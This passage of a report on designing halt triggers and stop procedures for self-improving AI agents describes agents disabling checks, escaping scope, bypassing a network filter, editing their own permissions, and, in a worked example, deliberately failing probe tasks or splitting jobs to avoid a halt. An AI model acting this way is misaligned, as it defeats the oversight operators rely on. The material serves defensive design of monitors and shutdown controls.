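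A time limit removes this problem. If the gate runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps, running the gate itself takes longer than $T$, so a candidate that contains the gate can't finish in time and earns no credit. The gate can now be right every time about the timed score, but that score is only a proxy for the agent's real ability, and one can rise while the other falls.

Moser and colleagues construct an example with $2k$ tasks. Version $i$ of the agent solves $i$ tasks quickly, solves $2k - 2i$ correctly but too slowly to count, and fails the remaining $i$. Its two scores are

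$$\text{timed score} = i, \qquad \text{true score} = i + (2k - 2i) = 2k - i.$$

With six tasks, so that $k = 3$, the agent develops like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow solution and loses another. The gate accepts all three updates, which is correct by its own measure, but the agent ends up solving half the tasks it could solve at the start. This can happen even if the agent doesn't cheat or know anything about the gate.

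Something similar could happen to the maintenance agent if its probe tasks have a ten-minute limit. A new skill that skips a project's slow tests would let the agent finish more repairs in time. It would also ruin the longer repairs that succeed only because those tests reveal a mistake.

The operator can fix this by using a short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally re-evaluating the agent with a larger budget. With a limit long enough for the slow solutions, version 0 scores 6 and version 3 scores 3, so the loss is obvious. The operator has to measure version 0 under the long limit too, which is another reason to keep a frozen copy of it.

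Moser and colleagues designed these programs to demonstrate such drift, so the result shows that it is possible but not how common it is. They also do not establish how fast drift can grow if the agent adapts to the schedule of the larger tests. Running those tests at irregular times would presumably make adapting harder.

### A lineage that forgot how to win

The Gomoku experiments include a more natural example. Ban and colleagues also built a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting design in which an earlier agent had disabled a check to raise its score. In their version, the agent repeatedly rewrote a program that plays Gomoku. Each new program received an evolutionary score that combined its win rates against three opponents with points for blocking threats, building strong formations and prolonging games against the strongest opponent. The score guided which programs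 the agent kept and built on.

Ban and colleagues later tested the main line of programs on 1,756 fixed positions, where a program passes if it makes a move that the rules identify as good, and in 20 games against the strongest opponent. (OB-4 was a side branch.)

| Program | Evolutionary score | Games won | Positions passed | Positions gained / lost since the previous program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
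| P0 (start) | not given | 20 | 48.7% | |
| OB-1 | 150.4 | 0 | 78.6% | not given |
| OB-2 | 275.2 | 15 | 70.7% | not given |
| OB-3 | 347.0 | 19 | 70.5% | not given |
| OB-5 | 357.8 | 9 | 64.6% | 0 / 103 |
| OB-6 | 312.6 | 0 | 63.0% | 0 / 29 |
| OB-7 | 312.6 | 0 | 63.0% | 1 / 0 |

OB-5 scored higher than OB-3, although it lost 103 positions, gained none and won ten fewer games. Eleven of its games reached the 200-move limit without a result, and the score rewards long games. OB-5 lost no games, while OB-3 lost one.

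The score was misleading for only one step before it fell. An operator who watched for a falling score would have stopped the line at OB-6, one program too late. Comparing each program's wins with those of the starting program, P0, would have signaled a problem much sooner, because P0 won all 20 games and none of its descendants did. But that test alone would have stopped the line at OB-1, before OB-3, which won nearly as often as P0 and passed far more of the fixed positions. OB-1 passed the most positions but lost every game. Neither measure alone is enough to show whether the agent has improved.

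### Measuring the distance from the start

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to stop self-improvement when it strays too far from its starting point. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, a Goal Drift Index compares the new answer with the first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{layout}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{spread}}.$$

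The components measure the change in the answer's meaning, its vocabulary, its length and format, and the overall distribution of recent answers. A small set of calibration tasks, on which people had labelled drift, supplied the weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44. Revision stops as soon as any of these conditions holds:

- the index exceeds its threshold
- the estimated risk of falling back from the best quality so far exceeds its threshold
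- an answer satisfies none of its constraints, such as being valid code
- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
- the model reaches the maximum number of cycles

Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. But Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without the safeguards, so there is no evidence that the safeguards prevented anything. Their paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and 91.5%) and the number of calibration tasks (6 and 18). The model also received feedback based on the correct answers, which an agent in real use wouldn't have.

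Comparing with the first answer avoids the problem of a moving baseline. But the index has a more basic fault for an improving agent, because it measures change without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. If the four components are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the index is 0.375, which is below the threshold. If the model then doubles the length of its answer and reorganises it completely, the layout component rises to 1, the index reaches 0.459 and the process stops, even if the answer has become correct.

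The rule about constraints, by contrast, is too lenient. It fires only when an answer breaks every constraint, so a single fabricated fact may not stop the agent. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications.

### Failures the agent does not report

An operator might hope that an agent good enough to improve itself would also notice when it starts to fail. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this with agents that write a program for a task, improve it over several rounds and then leave it to run without them. The agents also had to write checks on the conditions their programs relied on. Cao and colleagues then changed something in the environment and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half of its original score. For programs by Codex, they compared these checks with a one-line rule that raises an alarm when the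 number of successes falls below half its usual level:

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the one-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting server capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| Daily reports in AppWorld (simulated apps) | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

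One Seaquest program had to rescue divers, and it checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers it carried by one. When the experimenters made the divers swim away, the program never reached one, so the check never ran and no alarm went off, even though rescues fell to zero.

The missed failures were usually easy to repair. In three of the domains, Cao and colleagues called Codex again without telling it what had changed, and it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm. The improvement process had selected programs only for their scores, so it had not rewarded good checks.

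Codex's new programs missed far fewer failures when the instructions explained that only a broken check would call Codex back. The share missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of their AppWorld failures. Results outside Seaquest and AppWorld come from few independent programs, so those percentages could easily shift.

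In simulated ten-day deployments of Seaquest, programs that nobody repaired after a change kept 35% of their normal value. This rose to 46% when the program's own checks triggered repairs by the agent, Codex, and to 81% when the trigger was an outside monitor that had learned from 20 normal runs. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while still relying on the program's own checks added only one percentage point. Improving an agent's ability to fix itself therefore helps little if its operator relies on it to report its own failures.

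Like the drift alarm at the start of this section, that outside monitor raises false alarms. In three of the domains, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where a change had left the program working. The rule that counts successes rarely raised false alarms, but it needs an outcome that the program or its operator can observe. The maintenance agent has such an outcome, since the company eventually learns whether a repair held.

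### Developers' thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models also set limits on specific abilities, but they apply these limits to a whole model or company, over months. Karnofsky proposed an early version, called tripwire capabilities, in 2024. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds for AI that helps to build AI, based on a workshop with 20 participants.

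A developer crosses the lower threshold when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues propose that this has happened if giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the developer's software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so they suggest tracking substitutes, such as how much code agents write, how long a task agents can complete and how useful staff find them.

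The higher threshold covers agents that can quickly give themselves or other systems catastrophic abilities, such as developing new weapons of mass destruction. "Quickly" means within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. A full test would require letting the agents try, so a developer has to rely on weaker evidence.

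Crossing either threshold does not trigger an automatic stop. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want developers to have protections ready beforehand, and they estimate that most of these take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that waits to measure a crossing before starting would be far too late. They also suggest that governments arrange continuous evaluation of models in internal use, because government institutes at the time tested models only before public release. An agent that improves while working inside the company could pass a threshold long before such a test.

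Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, a level above High in its rating of cyber abilities. OpenAI paused the internal work on it that did not meet its strengthened controls. The company acted before it had proof, much like an operator who halts an agent when the upper end of the estimated range passes the ceiling. But people made the decision, not an automatic rule, and the pause covered only some of the work. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted.

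Anthropic's test for AI that speeds up AI research is a threshold on a rate, like part of Bostrom's ability tripwire: a sustained twofold acceleration. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained reduces the risk of a false alarm from one lucky quarter, but it lengthens the delay. If the pace doubled in January and the company waited for two full quarters of evidence, it would reach a verdict in July, after progress that would have taken a year at the old pace.

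## What happens when a trigger fires

The agent is still running when a trigger fires. The harness has to block new actions, deal with any already under way, and keep the agent stopped until an authorized person decides otherwise. Halt latency is the time between the trigger firing and the moment the agent can no longer act.

A full halt of the maintenance agent could go like this:

1. The harness refuses all new model calls and tool calls, including those from subagents.
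2. It finishes, cancels or reverses each action already under way.
3. It revokes the agent's passwords and access keys.
4. It saves the agent's memory, skills, log and unfinished files, and stores a hash of the copy on another machine.
5. It notifies the people on call.
6. Someone investigates the cause.
7. An authorised person restarts the agent, perhaps with narrower permissions, or retires it.

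Step 3 is necessary because programs that the agent started can keep running after it stops. If the agent has set up a script that deletes old files every ten minutes, the script can continue without the model for as long as its password is valid. The harness should have its own credentials so that it can revoke the agent's immediately and still reverse a half-finished change. Step 4 has to come before any restart, because a restart might overwrite the evidence.

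### Actions that a halt cannot take back

Suppose the maintenance agent sends a $30 payment request for a software licence, and the harness kills its process a tenth of a second later. The payment service still charges the card and sends a receipt, but the agent is no longer running to receive it. When the agent restarts and finds no receipt, it may pay again.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, deals with a related problem. To save time, his system starts a step before its input is ready, using a guess, and runs the step again if the guess was wrong. Running it again can't unsend an email, so he allows early starts for only three types of action. The same types are useful for deciding what to do with an action under way at a halt:

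| Type of action | Example | What the harness does at a halt |
|---|---|---|
| no outside effect | reading a file, drafting a patch | cancels it |
| same result however often it runs ("idempotent") | setting a component's version to 4.2 | cancels it and repeats it later if necessary |
| waiting for release | an email or patch in an outgoing queue | empties the queue |
| none of these | a payment already sent | asks the outside service what happened before any retry |

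An operator can move many actions from the last row to the third by adding a queue that holds each action for longer than the detection delay and the halt latency combined. If a monitor needs up to 15 minutes to flag a bad payment and the halt takes less than a minute, a 20-minute queue leaves enough time to withdraw the payment. The queue also delays every legitimate payment by 20 minutes.

Stopping immediately can also do more damage than finishing a step. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 customer records from one database table to another and deletes each original after copying it. A halt after 6,000 records leaves the customers split between two tables, and any program that reads only one gets wrong answers. Suppose repairing this would cost $5,000. If letting the agent finish carries a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage, finishing has an expected cost of only $500, so the harness should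 let it finish. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost rises to $10,000 and the harness should stop the agent immediately.

Whether an agent can safely finish its current operation depends partly on which trigger fired. An agent that has used up its budget can probably finish safely, so the halt can wait for the next safe point. After an integrity violation, there is little reason to trust the agent's next steps, so it is better for the harness to run a rollback script that the operator wrote in advance.

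Chemical plants have the same problem, and their operators shut down equipment in a fixed order. *The Law of Stop* distinguishes this sequenced shutdown from the escalator's stop button and puts AI agents in a third category. Many parties each control part of an agent, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For the maintenance agent, those points include the harness, the model's provider, the code repositories and every outside service it has a key to.

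### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central service that the company built after its agents' break-ins that summer. The service tracks every research job that uses a model and can cut off any of them.

Each job first obtains an identifier from Control Room and attaches it to every request it sends to a model. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model on the company's processors) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or an automatic monitor can stop a job, and in serious cases the monitor may do so without waiting for a person. Every engine then rejects the job's requests, whichever model they are for.

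OpenAI says a halt takes effect at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction to stop, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. This doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide on a halt. The delay occurs because Control Room caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and an engine can keep using a stored "yes" until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

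The check is in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so a safeguard in that code could easily break. The engines use far fewer versions of code, and every request passes through them. The halt therefore doesn't depend on the job's code, but this placement also limits what it can stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running after it loses access to the model. Any script, download or payment it has already started may therefore continue.

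Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down or someone disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again. This is safer, but a fault in one service can halt all of the company's research at once.

The system covers research only. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it offers to the public, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* notes that at launch the block applied to work on the most advanced models, with the rest due within days, and that nobody outside OpenAI had published a test of the 35-second figure. OpenAI has not published how often the system halts jobs by mistake. In August it estimated that the monitoring that feeds the system added roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored.

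### Whether the halt comes in time

A halt prevents harm only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{halt}} < T_{\text{harm}},$$

where $T_{\text{detect}}$ is the detection delay, $T_{\text{halt}}$ is the halt latency, and $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the problem to the first damage that nobody can reverse.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how delay can build up after an alert. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, which summarises the company's incident report, an agent in training got past a weak network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours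 after the alert.

Detection therefore took less than a tenth of the total time. With an automatic stop order and a latency of 35 seconds, the same run would have ended in under 16 minutes. If staff had used the full half hour that OpenAI now allows for ruling out a false alarm, it would have ended in about 46 minutes.

People can be slow to stop a machine even when they can see the danger. *The Law of Stop* describes a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

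For the maintenance agent, a faster switch would help with some problems and make no difference to others. Suppose its harness can cut it off in two seconds:

| Event | Detection delay | Time to harm | Does the halt come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a retry loop spends $1 a minute | 4 minutes, with a $4 cap per repair | 100 minutes, when the day's budget is gone | yes |
| a faulty patch waits for the nightly release | 15 minutes | several hours | yes |
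| the agent publishes the signing key | 15 minutes | seconds | no |
| success at finding security holes rises from 15% to 20% | 4 weeks, with 200 probe tasks a week | unknown | unknown |

No reaction is fast enough to stop the action involving the signing key, so the harness has to check that action beforehand and refuse it. For the drift alarm, a reaction time of two seconds is no better than one of 35 seconds, and only more probe tasks would speed up the halt.

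### A race between stopping and escaping

An agent that keeps trying a task it can't complete gets a new chance to do something forbidden on every attempt. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models this as a race. On each attempt, the agent may complete the task (with probability $s$), stop safely or ask a person for help ($g$), or take an action that has an effect outside its permitted scope ($e$), which Bouke calls an escape. A monitor may also halt it ($d$). If none of these happens, it tries again. Let $h_t = s_t + g_t + e_t + d_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$, if the run gets that far, ends it in one of these four ways. The chance that the run is still going when attempt $t$ begins is

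$$L_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{t-1}), \qquad L_1 = 1.$$

An escape on attempt $t$ therefore has probability $e_t L_t$, and adding these up gives the chance of an escape within $K$ attempts:

$$F_E(K) = e_1 L_1 + e_2 L_2 + \dots + e_K L_K.$$ If the four probabilities stay the same on every attempt, the sum simplifies to

$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right].$$

As the number of attempts grows, this approaches $e/h$. What matters in the long run is therefore how likely an escape is compared with the other ways a run can end. With invented probabilities for one of the maintenance agent's repairs:

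| Situation | $s$ | $g$ | $d$ | $e$ | Escape within 10 attempts | Within 100 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the repair is possible | 10% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |
| the repair is impossible | 0 | 5% | 4% | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| impossible, and no monitor can halt the agent | 0 | 5% | 0 | 1% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| impossible, and nothing ever stops the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |

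Over ten attempts, the escape risk in the worst case is only about twice that in the best case. Over hundreds of attempts, the chance of stopping accounts for most of the difference in risk. A monitor that raises alarms but never halts the agent belongs in the third row, because $d$ is still zero.

The July break-in fits the pattern for impossible tasks. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that agents were about 47 times as likely to coordinate out of scope on a task no model had ever solved as on one that at least one model had solved. Part of the difference may arise because agents spend longer on tasks they can't finish, which gives them more time to coordinate.

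The model also gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon h / e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor .$$

With a tolerance of 3%, the limit for the impossible repair in the second row is $\ln 0.7 / \ln 0.9 \approx 3.4$, so the agent may make three attempts. If the tolerance is at least $e/h$, which is 10% here, attempts need no limit.

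An operator can lower $e$ by reducing either the chance $a$ that the agent tries something out of scope or the chance $b$ that the action takes effect, because $e$ is the product of the two. If the agent tries something out of scope on 5% of attempts and the boundary lets a fifth of these actions through, $e$ is 1%, and halving either number halves $e$. Raising $g$ can also help a lot. Bouke cites a benchmark of contradictory programming tasks on which cheating fell from 54% to 9% once the agent could hand a task back to a person.

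If ten subagents each work independently on an impossible repair, and each has a 6.5% chance of escaping within ten attempts, the chance that at least one escapes is $1 - (1-0.065)^{10}$, or about 49%. Subagents that share a model and an environment are probably not independent, in which case the chance could be anywhere between 6.5% and 65%.

Bouke's unit is the attempt, so halt latency has to be converted from seconds to attempts. If a halt takes 35 seconds, an agent that makes an attempt every five seconds gets seven more. If each attempt has a 1% chance of escape, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 7%. But an agent that has just set off an alarm may be in the middle of an attack, when each attempt could be more likely to succeed. At 20% per attempt, the chance of an escape is 79%.

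The model's weak point is its inputs. The formula for $K_{\max}$ assumes constant probabilities, which may be wrong if the agent knows how many attempts remain or learns from each blocked one. Operators also can't look up the right values. Bouke audited 102 published safety evaluations of agents, and none reported everything needed to estimate the full model. Only 20 recorded both violations and safe stops, and 79 counted an exhausted budget as an ordinary failure. An operator who wants these numbers has to log how every attempt ended, including those the boundary blocked.

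### Who may clear a halt

If the maintenance agent were allowed to clear its own drift alarm, it could do so just by adopting its current pass rate as the new baseline. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) rules this out by requiring that the system that runs the agent never change $\mathcal{A}_0$, the record of what the operator approved, so that $\mathcal{A}_0(t) = \mathcal{A}_0(0)$ for every time $t$.

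Fernandez doesn't require a person for every halt. He calls a halt transient if the drift reading returns below its threshold within a set window, and persistent if it stays above the threshold for the whole window. After a transient halt, an automatic recovery routine may restart the agent, with a limit on the number of tries. A persistent halt needs a decision from a named person, who can choose to

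- resume, which permits one restart within a stated scope
- deny, which permanently bars the action in question
- recalibrate, which is the only way to change the baseline.

A 14-day window suits the maintenance agent's soft drift flag, which goes up when its CUSUM score reaches 3. With 20 probes a day, the score of an unchanged agent falls by about 0.4 a day, so a false alarm usually clears within days. If the pass rate has really risen to 50%, the score rises by about 0.4 a day and passes the hard threshold of 6.9 after roughly ten days. But a reading that keeps dipping just below the threshold produces one transient halt after another. An operator could close this loophole by treating the third transient halt in a month as persistent.

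In Fernandez's design, the system assembles the evidence for a persistent halt: a hash of the baseline, the drift reading, the time, the cause and a hash of the agent's history. An authorized person adds a decision, with its reasons and scope, and signs the whole package with a private key that the system doesn't have, so the system can't forge an approval and the person can't later deny giving it. A serial number prevents anyone from reusing an approval. The list of people who may sign is read-only, and changing it takes another signed decision.

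A signature shows who made a decision but doesn't make the decision a good one. The key's owner or a thief can sign a reckless restart. Requiring two signatures helps if one key is stolen. In a simulation, a verifier that required two signatures rejected all 2,000 attempts made with one stolen key. Fernandez also proves that every halt reaches a resolution, but the proof assumes that someone eventually signs, and the agent stays off if nobody does. His tests of this claim used a mock model, so they show little about how the design would work with real agents and tired staff.

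Some products let the user dismiss the alarm. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. That works when the stakes are low, but the user wants the job done, which gives them a reason to dismiss the alarm. After a persistent halt, someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the agent should decide whether to resume it.

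A restart can also come with new conditions. On 1 October, OpenAI resumed the training it had paused after the September incident but cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In another case, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the demonstrated method and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. According to *The Law of Stop*, current law almost never provides for this kind of gradual, evidence-based reopening.

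### What the law requires

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system, and those few focus on the means of stopping it. *The Law of Stop* surveys forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems that a person can interrupt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and that then halt in a safe state. The clause doesn't specify a signal or threshold, who may press the button, or what counts as a safe state. A Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

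A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached the US Congress in July 2026. By early October, Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, and state laws imposed duties to report, assess or disclose. An executive order of 5 June acknowledges the risks of agents but doesn't specify who may order a halt. A week after that order, the Commerce Department had to use export controls.

*The Law of Stop* argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides the harder questions of who may stop a system and on what evidence. It proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, emergency powers to order a stop at the level of computing infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. It also calls for fallbacks that work without AI if the stop fails.

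Its own data somewhat support the emphasis on working stops. In incidents where someone could in principle have stopped a harmful system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so this split depends on their classifications of what might have happened.

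None of these provisions and proposals specifies the pass rate at which to halt the maintenance agent, so its operator has to choose the triggers.

### A complete policy for the maintenance agent

The policy below puts the earlier choices together. A "full halt" means all seven steps from the start of this section.

| Trigger | Signal | Threshold | Action | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | failed attempts at one repair | 3 | hand the repair to a person | automatic, with the next repair |
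| Repair budget | settled and in-flight charges for one repair | $4 | save the draft and end the repair | automatic, with the next repair |
| Daily budget | settled charges, in-flight charges and $5 for saving work | more than $100 | refuse new jobs and let running ones finish | automatic, at midnight |
| Exact integrity check | altered protected files, model calls missing from the monitor, or checks with no result | more than 0 | full halt | the head of security, after finding the cause |
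| Judged integrity check | repairs that a reviewing model flags | 1 | pause the repair; full halt if nobody rules out a violation within 30 minutes | the engineer on call |
| Drift, soft flag | CUSUM scores for a rise and a fall, from 20 probe tasks a day | 3 | suspend publishing and run all 200 probe tasks | automatic, if the score falls below 3 within 14 days |
| Drift, hard flag | the same scores | 6.9, or 14 days at 3 or above | full halt | two approvers, after recertification |
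| Security skill | CUSUM score for a rise from 15% to 20%, from 200 security tasks a week | 6.9 | full halt | two approvers, after recertification |

The agent may hand back any repair it considers impossible. Patches, emails and payments wait in a queue for 20 minutes. With one score for rises and one for falls, the soft drift flag will raise a false alarm about once every three weeks. This is tolerable because the agent can keep working on repairs while the flag is up.

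When several triggers fire, the strictest action applies, the log records all of them, and the agent restarts only after each trigger's own reset is complete.

Suppose the agent has six subagents running. At 13:58, one of them traces a fault to another team's code. The subagent adds that team's repository to the list of permitted repositories, which it can do because someone set the permissions on the list's file wrongly. At 14:05, it puts a patch for the other team's code in the outgoing queue.

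At 14:10 the agent requests a seventh job, and the harness runs its checks. Settled charges are $83, the six running jobs could cost up to $2 each, and the reserve for saving work is $5, for a total of up to $100. A seventh job could raise that to $102, so the daily budget trigger fires. In the same check, the integrity trigger also fires because the hash of the repository list doesn't match the record.

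The budget trigger alone would let the six jobs finish, but the integrity trigger requires a full halt. Within two seconds, the harness is refusing every model call. It cancels three test runs and empties the queue, including the five-minute-old patch. One subagent is halfway through replacing a component, so the harness runs the rollback script. Another has called a paid service that hasn't responded, so the harness records the maximum charge of $2 until it does. The harness then revokes the agent's keys, saves a copy of everything and pages the head of security.

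By 16:00 she has found the cause, a skill the agent wrote on Monday with an instruction to add any repository it finds missing from the list. She deletes the skill, restores the list and corrects the file's permissions. The paid service confirms a single charge of $1.40. Because the set of skills has changed, she also orders a full round of probe tasks, which has its own allowance. The agent passes 83 of 200, well within the range for an unchanged agent. At 17:30 she signs a decision to resume, but the agent stays off until the budget resets at midnight.

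If the harness had logged only the first trigger to fire, as Awaken does, the record would have shown a routine budget stop. The agent would have restarted at midnight with the other team's repository still on its list.

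## How the agent may respond to the stop rule

The maintenance agent's policy ends any repair that costs more than $4. An agent that knows this can split a $6 repair into two $3 repairs so that the trigger never fires. It can do this without malice or even a plan, because if it keeps whichever skills lead to finished repairs, it will keep one that splits large jobs. A known trigger changes the behaviour it measures whenever the agent does better with the signal on one side of the threshold.

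### What the agent gains or loses from a halt

Let $G$ be the value to the agent of carrying on and $H$ the value of being halted. If it leaves the signal alone, the chance of a halt is $p$. If it manipulates the signal, at a cost of $c$, the chance becomes $q$. Its gain from manipulation is

$$\big[(1-q)G + qH - c\big] - \big[(1-p)G + pH\big] = (p-q)(G-H) - c.$$

Suppose the maintenance agent's score is the number of repairs it finishes, and a drift halt would make it miss a week's work, or 200 repairs. It has become much better at finding security holes, so an honest attempt at the probe tasks has a 90% chance of halting it. Failing some of them on purpose lowers the chance to 2% and takes as long as one repair. On average, the agent would finish 20 of the week's repairs if it attempted the tasks honestly and 195 if it failed some on purpose.

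$G-H$ is negative for an agent that gains from being stopped. Suppose its score is the percentage of its repairs that hold. All ten so far have held, but it expects to end the week at 80%. A halt now would leave its score at 100%, so $G-H$ is −20 points. Raising the chance of a halt from 2% to 90% gains it 17.6 points, minus whatever it loses by doing so. It could raise the chance that much by spending its whole budget early.

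If $G = H$, manipulation gains nothing and still costs $c$. Several of the proposals below try to bring an agent to this point.

### Compensating the agent for a halt

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a "corrigible" AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The researchers looked for a suitable utility function (a formula that scores outcomes for the agent to maximise) for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should neither prevent the press nor cause it. It should also ensure that any new agents it builds behave the same way, and otherwise carry out its task.

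Utility indifference was one proposed way to remove an agent's reason to resist being stopped. Armstrong (2010) introduces the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat only gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An indifferent AI would have no such reason. If it expects utility $G$ when it keeps running and $H$ when it is halted, a compensating reward of $G - H$ for being halted leaves it with $G$ either way.

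This assumes that designers can write the agent's utility function and calculate the compensation correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a naive calculation fails. Suppose the maintenance agent expects 100 points from its work, but stopping for a drift test uses up time worth 40 points. If the compensation for being halted equals what the agent expects to earn once it has reached the test, the agent gets 60 points whether or not the test halts it. It can therefore still gain 40 points by avoiding the test.

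Soares and colleagues proved that none of the designs they considered meets the requirement about new agents, according to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). *Human Control* (2023) adds that an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment it uses only during a shutdown.

Utility indifference applies to automatic triggers as well as human orders, since the calculation is the same whatever causes the halt. But an agent that is indifferent to halts has no reason to report a broken monitor. It also has no reason to try hard on probe tasks, so the operator would have to reward success on them separately.

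### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that are repeatedly interrupted while they learn by trial and error. As *The Law of Stop* summarises the result, such an agent may learn to avoid or seek the interruptions, and only some learning methods can prevent this.

Suppose an agent can choose between two kinds of repair. The first earns 10 points when completed, but a trigger interrupts half of these repairs, and interrupted repairs earn nothing. The second earns 7 points and is never interrupted. An agent that learns from average results values the first kind at 5 and switches to the second, so it has learned to avoid the trigger.

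*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a method called Q-learning avoids this because it behaves as if the agent will always act optimally in future. After each action it moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. The maximum refers to the best next action even if an interruption kept the agent from taking it, so the first kind of repair keeps its value of 10.

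Here too, the interruption can come from a person or from code. But the argument assumes that the interruption only overrides some actions and that learning then continues. If a halt ends the run permanently, the agent receives no further reward and may learn to avoid halts.

It also doesn't cover an agent such as a language model, which can read about the $4 limit in a document and plan around it without ever having been interrupted. The maintenance agent could also record in a skill which jobs tend to get cut off, so the operator should search new skills for references to the triggers.

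### Deferring to someone who knows better

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives the agent a reason to accept a halt. The agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Let $U$ be the value of its planned action to the person. If the person knows $U$ and stops the action whenever it is negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0),$$

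so leaving the decision to the person is at least as good, on average, as either acting regardless or doing nothing.

Suppose a patch has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points and a 10% chance of doing 20 points of damage. Publishing it regardless is worth $9 - 2 = 7$ points on average. Letting a well-informed person block it if it is harmful raises the average to 9 points.

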